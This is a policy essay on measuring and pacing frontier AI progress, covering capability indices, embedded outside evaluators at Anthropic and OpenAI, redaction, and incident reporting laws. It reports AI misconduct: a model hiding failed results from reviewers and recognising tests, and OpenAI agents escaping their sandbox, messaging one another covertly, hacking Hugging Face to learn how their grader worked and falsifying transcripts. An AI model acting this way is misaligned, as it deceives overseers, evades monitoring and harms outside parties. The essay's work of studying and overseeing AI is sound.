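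A common scale makes it possible to calculate how fast AI is advancing. Epoch AI's analysis of the frontier in September 2026 found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain takes about four months (5 / 14 × 12 = 4.3).

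Suppose two governments agree that no developer's best score may rise by more than 10 points a year. An inspector scores a developer's best model, later scores whichever model is then its best, and divides the difference by the time between the two tests. Assume each score has a standard error of 2 points (an invented figure) and the errors are independent. The standard error of the difference is then √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, so the 95% interval around the difference extends about 5.5 points either way. The table shows what the inspector would typically find if the developer's best score were really rising by 14 points a year.

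| Time between the two scores | Measured gain | Yearly rates consistent with the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 points | −8 to 36 points |
| 6 months | 7 points | 3 to 25 points |
| 12 months | 14 points | 8.5 to 19.5 points |
| 24 months | 28 points | 11 to 17 points |

This developer is exceeding the limit by 40%, yet after a year the inspector could not rule out that it was complying. Ruling that out would typically take about 17 months. By then the developer's best model would have gained another 19 points, nearly the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The inspector could do better by scoring every model in between, and some errors would cancel out if they affected both scores equally. But a speed limit in index points would still need a wide margin.

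Irregular releases make the limit even less clear. A gain of five points is a rate of 30 a year if the two models come out two months apart, and 10 a year if they come out six months apart. A developer could formally comply by delaying the release of a finished model while its own staff used it every day. The limit could apply to each company's score or to the record across all companies. A company that goes from 155 to 170 gains 15 points but stays below the record of 174, so a limit on each company would mainly restrain those catching up. A limit on the record would not settle which company has to stop.

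A model with a high score may still be unable to do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### How much AI research AI now does

Companies' records of how they use AI could give an earlier warning than test scores, since AI may take over more of the research before the resulting models appear. At Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code by May. The company has also published a broader measure, the share of its research and development work led by AI. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). The two measures differ so much because an AI can write most of the code for a project that a person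 leads.

OpenAI uses a different measure. Faisal reports that the company valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. This shows how heavily OpenAI relies on the agents, but it is weak evidence of what they contributed. Nobody independent has audited either company's figures, and they can't be used to rank the two companies. If developers agreed on one measure, such as the share of experiments that AI both proposed and ran, outsiders could at least follow the trend.

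Experiments can measure AI's effect on research more directly. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot was small, covered only one task and had no group working without AI. Still, a rival could repeat the experiment independently, which it cannot do with a company's internal statistics.

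Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for the speed of AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company crosses it when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's work on research is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's assessment of the company put the pace at about double, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). That range extends from well below the threshold to far above it. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain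 but had no decisive evidence.

Some critics think the public charts make AI look much more capable than it is in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

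Part of this gap is unsurprising, because real research is messier than a benchmark, and METR expects horizons to vary enormously between kinds of work. Naam's more serious point is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, a limit based on benchmarks and a limit based on internal work would take effect at quite different times.

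### Models that recognise a test

On 29 November 2026 the directors of the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI development could accelerate and increasingly pass to AI systems, while people became less able to monitor those systems (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). In a passage that Faisal quotes, they said they believed that capabilities could advance faster than oversight on the current course, but described themselves as "highly uncertain".

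They also told Burnham that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. The institute's advice, reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), was that today's safety methods have "significant limitations", and that there is no reliable evidence they will work on more capable systems. So even if governments could measure capability perfectly, they would not know how much of it is safe.

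The institute's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows why monitoring is difficult. Faisal reports that the model hid failed results from reviewers. When Astra reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering. This is worrying because companies increasingly use AI to check other AI. Astra also suspected that someone was examining it in 85% of runs.

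A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual and so look safer than it is. It might also do worse on purpose, which would make progress look slower. The model's suspicion doesn't prove that it did either, but an inspector who sees a low score would have to consider whether the model was unable to do the task or didn't try.

In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, a researcher who has spent almost five years at OpenAI argues that this problem undermines the case for pacing. The researcher expects that as models become more aware of their situation, experiments will reveal almost nothing about how the models would act if humans could not constrain them. Models would then seem increasingly well behaved whether or not they were. If this is right, the extra time from a slowdown would be less useful, because researchers could not learn what they need from tests.

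The argument is stronger for tests of behaviour than for tests of capability. A model that solves a hard problem has shown that it can, whether or not it believes it is being watched. Inspectors can also use records of ordinary work, which contain no artificial test for the model to recognise, although it may still assume that someone is monitoring it. The main danger for a speed limit is that a model deliberately fails tests. Inspectors could look for this by comparing the model's test scores with what the developer's own staff achieve with it.

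### Models that outsiders do not see

The public record leaves out many of the most capable models. METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, and says that its list doesn't cover every public model. In May 2026 it had no figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

Outsiders sometimes see a model early. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, 47 days before the model's release. It judged the model substantially better than its predecessor at tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. At 14 points a year, 47 days of progress adds only about 2 points on Epoch's index. The blind spot grows if a company holds a model longer before release or if progress speeds up, and it has no definite size for a model the company never releases.

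Outsiders cannot always pass on what they learn. Anthropic reviewed and could edit METR's summary of Mythos 5.2, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Governments are not much better placed. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and pressed them on what they were seeing in their own research. Few leaders could get such a conversation, and those who did would still have to rely on what the companies told them. Counts of chips and data centres would provide some independent evidence, but of a developer's resources rather than what it has achieved with them.

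Rivals must also trust whoever does the measuring. METR and Epoch are private American organisations, and the AI Security Institute belongs to the British government. The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to a shared evidence base, since more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. It gives negotiators a common account of what scientists know and where they disagree, but it relies on the same few sources. foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes METR's chart as one of the report's key references. The 2026 edition also came out in February, before most of the models and measurements described here. An annual report can help governments agree on methods, but it is too slow for detecting when a developer has crossed a limit.

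### How far the followers are behind

The lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is a rough measure of how far the leaders are ahead of everyone else. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The lag therefore varies by ability, and these figures understate the distance to leading developers' unreleased models.

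If followers were three months behind, a limit that applied only to the leaders would not stay effective for long. At 14 points a year, three months of progress is 3.5 points. If the leaders slowed to 7 points a year and the followers continued at 14, the followers would catch up in six months. If the leaders stopped altogether, it would take three months. In Gan's model, catching up takes longer because followers slow down as the gap closes. But even if that doubled the time, within a year the best model in the world would be one that nobody could withdraw.

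The lag also gives governments a warning period. If a leading public model proves able to help with a serious cyberattack, they can expect a downloadable model to do the same within perhaps three to seven months. They could use that time to patch vulnerable systems and bring the developers of open-weight models into the agreement. The warning would come earlier if the leading developers reported what their unreleased models could do.

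## Placing outside evaluators inside AI companies

The people who know an unreleased model's capabilities work for the company that built it. Embedded evaluators, the outsiders in the first step of Amodei's plan, work alongside them. Two developers began such arrangements in autumn 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. A month later OpenAI signed narrower agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research and Transluce study how AI models misbehave, and Goodfire analyses the computations inside them. Both companies had also promised outside audits when they joined the White House accord.

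### What tests of a finished model miss

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly received a model shortly before its release, after training had ended. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for instance by running unauthorised copies of itself or tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use AI. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo adds that the behaviour behind July's attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so no test of a final version could have caught it.

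Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. An evaluator who can test several checkpoints can find out roughly when a bad habit appeared and what the company was rewarding at the time. An evaluator who has only the finished model can see whether the habit is still visible, but further training may have taught the model to hide it.

Access to unreleased models shows outsiders how far the company has got. Anthropic told METR when each model had become available to most of its employees. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) considers these dates among the most useful facts in METR's later assessment. Without them, outsiders could not place a model that the company never releases on the same timeline as the public ones.

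Evaluators can also examine how a company uses and supervises its own AI. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR lists a similar exercise at OpenAI in October that also found new vulnerabilities. Testing a finished model would not have revealed these weaknesses, because they were in the monitoring.

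Conversations with staff are the least formal kind of access and possibly the hardest to replace. Evaluators can use records to answer questions they thought to ask, but Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

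Evaluators still need skill as well as access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. She also pointed out that an AI agent is a model plus the software around it, and that better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An evaluator who gets the model without the company's software could badly underestimate what the company's staff can do with the model.

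### Bank supervisors as a precedent

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, has long stationed examiners in the largest ones. They read internal reports and question managers instead of waiting for the published accounts. The reasons for doing this also apply to AI. Insiders know far more than outsiders, conditions can change between public reports, and a failure would hurt people who had no say in the risk.

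The comparison is much weaker on authority. A bank cannot send its examiners home, and the agencies behind them can order it to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it. The point about authority is correct for the current arrangement, but METR's presence could still be useful, since a company may behave differently when outsiders can publish what they see.

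Bank examiners publish very little. American supervisors keep their ratings of individual banks secret, and the public accepts this because the supervisors can act on what they find. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so nearly all of its influence comes from publication. Heavy redaction therefore weakens an AI evaluator more than secrecy weakens a bank examiner.

Banking also has agreed standards. An examiner can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum, but there is no equivalent number for the risk of losing control of an AI system. Even authority and clear standards are not always enough. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from Federal Reserve supervisors, who had seen many of the problems but had been too slow to make the bank fix them.

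### The terms that decide how independent an evaluator is

Anyone designing such an arrangement has to decide who selects and pays the evaluator. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should have relevant expertise, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. METR is funded by donations and raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But both rely on the companies for access and for the computing power to run the companies' models, and METR could do little of its current work if the companies withdrew these.

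A company can pay its evaluators without compromising them. The Comptroller's office gets most of its money from fees on the banks it supervises, but banks must pay those fees regardless of what the examiners find. AI companies choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back, which puts pressure on the evaluators. A compulsory levy, with a public body assigning the evaluators, would remove much of that pressure. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

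Personal ties are harder to deal with. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The objection is fair, though few people can do this work and most of them know one another. Evaluators could at least declare their ties and agree not to take jobs at the company for some time afterwards. OpenAI's protocols include sections on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

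The next decision is what the evaluator may see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists what its staff will receive, and says that they can ask for more but that OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This protection takes little effort, and other evaluators could copy it. It doesn't give the evaluator any more access, but it means that refusals do some harm to the company's reputation.

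Evaluators disagree about who should set the questions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to confirm or refute, so that everyone has a definite result to argue about. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will test the claim that models have not tried to subvert their developers' control during internal use. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that most companies' claims are still too vague to verify and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have evaluators form their own hypotheses and look for evidence, as scientists do.

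Cotra's approach is better suited to current knowledge, because a company that writes the claims can leave out the subject that worries it most. But a treaty or law will eventually need claims that an inspector can mark true or false. An evaluator could reasonably spend part of its time on the company's claims and the rest on its own questions.

Companies can also restrict what evaluators publish. The most familiar restriction is redaction, the company's removal of confidential material from the evaluator's report. A less obvious one covers what employees tell evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's rule that it cannot publish information based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Some rule like this is sensible, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip.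 But it also lets the company keep a problem out of the report if an employee mentions it and nobody has written it down. Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI declined to attest to something, and how that limited its conclusions.

Finally, someone has to decide what happens after a bad finding. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR found that a staff survey Anthropic had cited was weak evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions, among other problems. It also thought the overall argument overlooked an important possibility, that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. METR published these criticisms and continued to work with Anthropic, so the relationship can evidently survive criticism.

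But a critical review does not oblige the company to change anything. Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. The published terms don't give Transluce a right to delay a training run or a release. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight when making decisions.

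### The Anthropic and OpenAI agreements compared

OpenAI's four agreements differ from one another. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with the terms that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce have described.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
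| **Duration** | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| **Scope** | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Whether models try to subvert human control in training, tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect it | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, using a handful of models |
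| **What staff say** | METR held about 15 interviews for its November assessment | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently | The published terms list no interviews |
| **Redaction** | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what falls into them | OpenAI can request it for confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for any non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
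| **What the evaluator can say about limits** | In November, whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | How redactions and refused attestations affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in the table, because the public has no other way to learn about these models. Transluce will have access to at least one of them. OpenAI's safety committee will receive the complete findings, so a worrying result should at least reach people who can question the executives.

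OpenAI's other two agreements are quite different. Goodfire's researchers will study the internals of models to help monitor and debug training, and their main audience is OpenAI's own staff. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, and it plans to publish some findings, but a rival company would learn little from its presence about whether OpenAI was keeping a promise.

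METR's planned work at OpenAI is closer to an inspection. METR intends to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests missed. It would set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access the two sides agree on. A second assessment would test OpenAI's monitoring, but the two sides have only a preliminary agreement on it.

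Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access", and critics judge the arrangements against that promise. Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to that. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo's pre-approved list gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with something awkward to report would probably hesitate. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He welcomes the programme and the choice of partners, but considers Altman's promise unfulfilled.

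OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A narrow pilot is a reasonable way to start if wider access follows, and Transluce's plan for early 2027 will be an early sign of whether it does.

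A narrow scope also reduces deterrence. Suppose a company is secretly breaking a rule. An evaluator will expose it only if the evidence lies within the agreed scope, the evaluator recognises it, and the evaluator can tell somebody who will act. If the chances of these are 60%, 80% and 80%, the overall chance of exposure is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 38%. That would be just enough to deter a breach like the one in the earlier example, where the chance of detection must exceed one in three. If a narrower agreement cuts the first figure to 40%, the overall chance falls to about 26% and the company does better by cheating. The numbers are invented, but because the chances multiply, excellent evaluators cannot make up for seeing only a small part of the company.

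### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 used inside access to estimate how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa says that the access exceeded METR's expectations, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

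For the main measurement, METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index before and after October 2025. The scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks were and made other reasonable changes to the analysis. Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic had also been progressing rather slowly before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was. With models from all developers in the analysis, the figure was only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be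 less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

Most of the team settled on a doubling for tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. They also relied on other evidence, much of which isn't public.

METR then asked how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Other factors, such as hiring, probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. METR called this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the answer. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI.

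In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It is also compatible with a mere doubling of progress. Suppose that a fraction f of the time needed to build a better model goes on work that AI speeds up twelvefold, while the rest, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. The overall speed-up is then

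1 / ((1 − f) + f / 12)

This equals 2 when f is about 0.55. Even if AI did that part of the work instantly, the overall speed-up would be only 2.2, because the waiting would remain. If the polls are even roughly right, further acceleration at Anthropic depends mainly on whether AI can shorten the slow parts.

### What the redactions hide

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, and it removed most of METR's key evidence. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where its findings depended on redacted information. It included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

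Anthropic did not control the conclusions, so the estimate that the pace has doubled is the honest opinion of outsiders who saw far more than the public has. The pace has very probably risen, since even the low end of METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is above 1. But readers can't tell which end of that range the hidden evidence supported. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

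Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. But a second opinion would be most useful when the evidence is ambiguous, since readers lose little by taking an evaluator's word for a clear measurement.

The assessment also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Brinsa reports, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The confidential version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been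 more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was not false, but the wording mattered because the company's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling. Nobody outside the company could have spotted the problem without reading the confidential version.

This case is an imperfect test of the new arrangement at Anthropic, because nine of the eleven weeks came before the company announced employee-like access. The redaction rules also differed. This assessment allowed redaction of anything non-public, while the October terms allow it only within set categories. That change may make less difference than it seems to, because Anthropic decides what belongs in each category. It described the November redactions as removing information that could help other developers go faster, and a category for commercially sensitive research could easily cover the same material.

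### The case for keeping some evidence secret

Anthropic says that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as those about compute and training, are commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. He argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That would work against the purpose of an assessment meant to support a slowdown. Withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed to the redactions.

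Companies also have to worry about leaks. An evaluator that works inside several rival companies would be an especially attractive target for attackers. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes no sensitive information got out in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

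Cotra argues the opposite, that as much of the underlying evidence as possible should be published. Companies mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry need evidence before they can contribute seriously to setting standards, and they gain much less from faster AI development than company employees do. Publication also lets people judge the evaluators. If evaluators report only their verdicts, a company can hire a friendly evaluator without anyone knowing.

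Her example of good practice is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which she says let a careful reader interpret the evidence about as well as she could. METR's later assessment of Anthropic falls well short of that standard. Some of the difference is probably due to the subject. An account of how agents broke into another company need not reveal much about how to train a better model, but evidence about the pace of research often does. If so, redaction will be heaviest on the pace of research, the question that matters most for pacing.

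Evaluators could partly avoid this problem by publishing ratios instead of amounts. METR's figure of 1.9, for example, reveals nothing about how Anthropic trains its models. They could also release some evidence after a delay, once it no longer helps a competitor. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier exercise with several developers, METR wrote a private report for each developer and then a public report containing what the developers agreed to disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, so that a company could not choose to be assessed only when it had good news.

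When evidence has to stay secret, a second evaluator with no ties to the first could read the full version and state publicly whether it supports the conclusions. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce partly provides this check by giving the safety committee an unredacted copy. But that committee belongs to the foundation's own board, and a rival would want a reader OpenAI had not chosen.

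## Getting incident reports and insiders' warnings out

Embedded evaluators see only what falls within their agreed scope, so most bad news about an unreleased model still comes from the company's own staff. It can reach outsiders if the company reports an incident to a regulator or to the people affected, or if an employee speaks up without the company's approval. Either way, several people have to act in turn, and the news goes no further if one of them doesn't.

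| Step | Company's incident report | Employee's warning |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A monitoring tool or a researcher spots odd behaviour | An employee sees a danger, or sees managers ignoring one |
| Understanding | Someone realises that it is more than a technical fault | The employee decides it is serious enough to risk a job over |
| Passing it on | Staff tell somebody who can stop the work | The employee tells a manager, who may fix the problem or bury it |
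| Going outside | Executives and lawyers decide whether the law requires a report | The employee finds a recipient to whom the law allows disclosure |
| Acting | A regulator understands the report, and warns others or demands changes | The recipient believes the employee and is able to check the claim |

### How OpenAI found out about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave one another messages, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August contains enough detail to reconstruct who knew what.

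| Date | What happened | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team sees an agent doing this and using the shared message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects agents probing OpenAI's network | On-call staff trace the activity to the test and advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigates an internal service that heavy agent activity has knocked out | Responders find that the service has been under hostile control, but the leaders in charge of incident response don't see why the agents' messages matter |
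| 6–7 July | OpenAI tells the service's maker, JFrog, about the software flaw, then resumes the tests | JFrog knows about the flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | The public knows about the attack but not who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected | Neither company has made the connection |
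| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems, and it starts shutting down the test | OpenAI sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies compare notes and realise that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public knows who was responsible |

In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) says his favourite detail is the moment of discovery, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

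About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the announcement. OpenAI's staff had noticed the warning signs but failed to understand them. For most of that time the company doesn't seem to have been hiding anything, since it went public a day after it made the connection. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the warning signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

Software security has a long-established practice of telling the maker about a flaw, and OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's software within a day. OpenAI had no comparable practice for reporting how a model had behaved, so it restarted the tests without first doing so.

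OpenAI's later conduct is harder to excuse. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) lists further attacks by its agents on a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites, which became public in September. OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman responded, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." Koch supports AI whistleblowers and argues against self-policing, but OpenAI had just published a long report on the dangers of missed signals and had little reason to be slow.

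### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI let outsiders examine the July attack during its own investigation. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents attacked Hugging Face even though they recognised that doing so was outside their assigned task.

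The investigators also came to a different view of the motive. OpenAI described agents trying to steal the solutions to their tasks. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, but believed that an automated marker would check how they had got them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marking worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI's marker did not check how the agents got their answers. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not have removed the motive for the attack.

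METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two organisations may be counting different things, but the discrepancy matters because incident reports rely on accurate logs. If OpenAI had been the only source, readers would not know about the discrepancy.

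OpenAI limited METR's investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That left out the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's systems, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes. METR therefore could not investigate why people who saw the warning signs let the tests continue, which is the most important question for incident reporting. It also had no access to the unreleased model that did most of the damage, and it relied on AI agents that were often unreliable to read the enormous transcripts.

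Commenters on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted to the forum LessWrong praised the investigators but criticised the terms of the investigation. One wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and said legislators should consider compelling companies to allow it after severe incidents.

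METR admits that depending on an invitation influenced its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, because it knew its findings might discourage companies from calling in investigators after the next incident. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing this influence. An investigator who could return without an invitation would not have to weigh what to publish against the risk of losing future access.

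METR had already proposed a more systematic approach, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Companies would log every case of serious agent misbehaviour and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing the work or at least reviewing it. METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

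### What companies must report by law

The rules that matter most to frontier developers are those of California, the European Union and New York. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and the EU's rules are in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

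| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What to report** | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely | Largely the same | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
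| **To whom** | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
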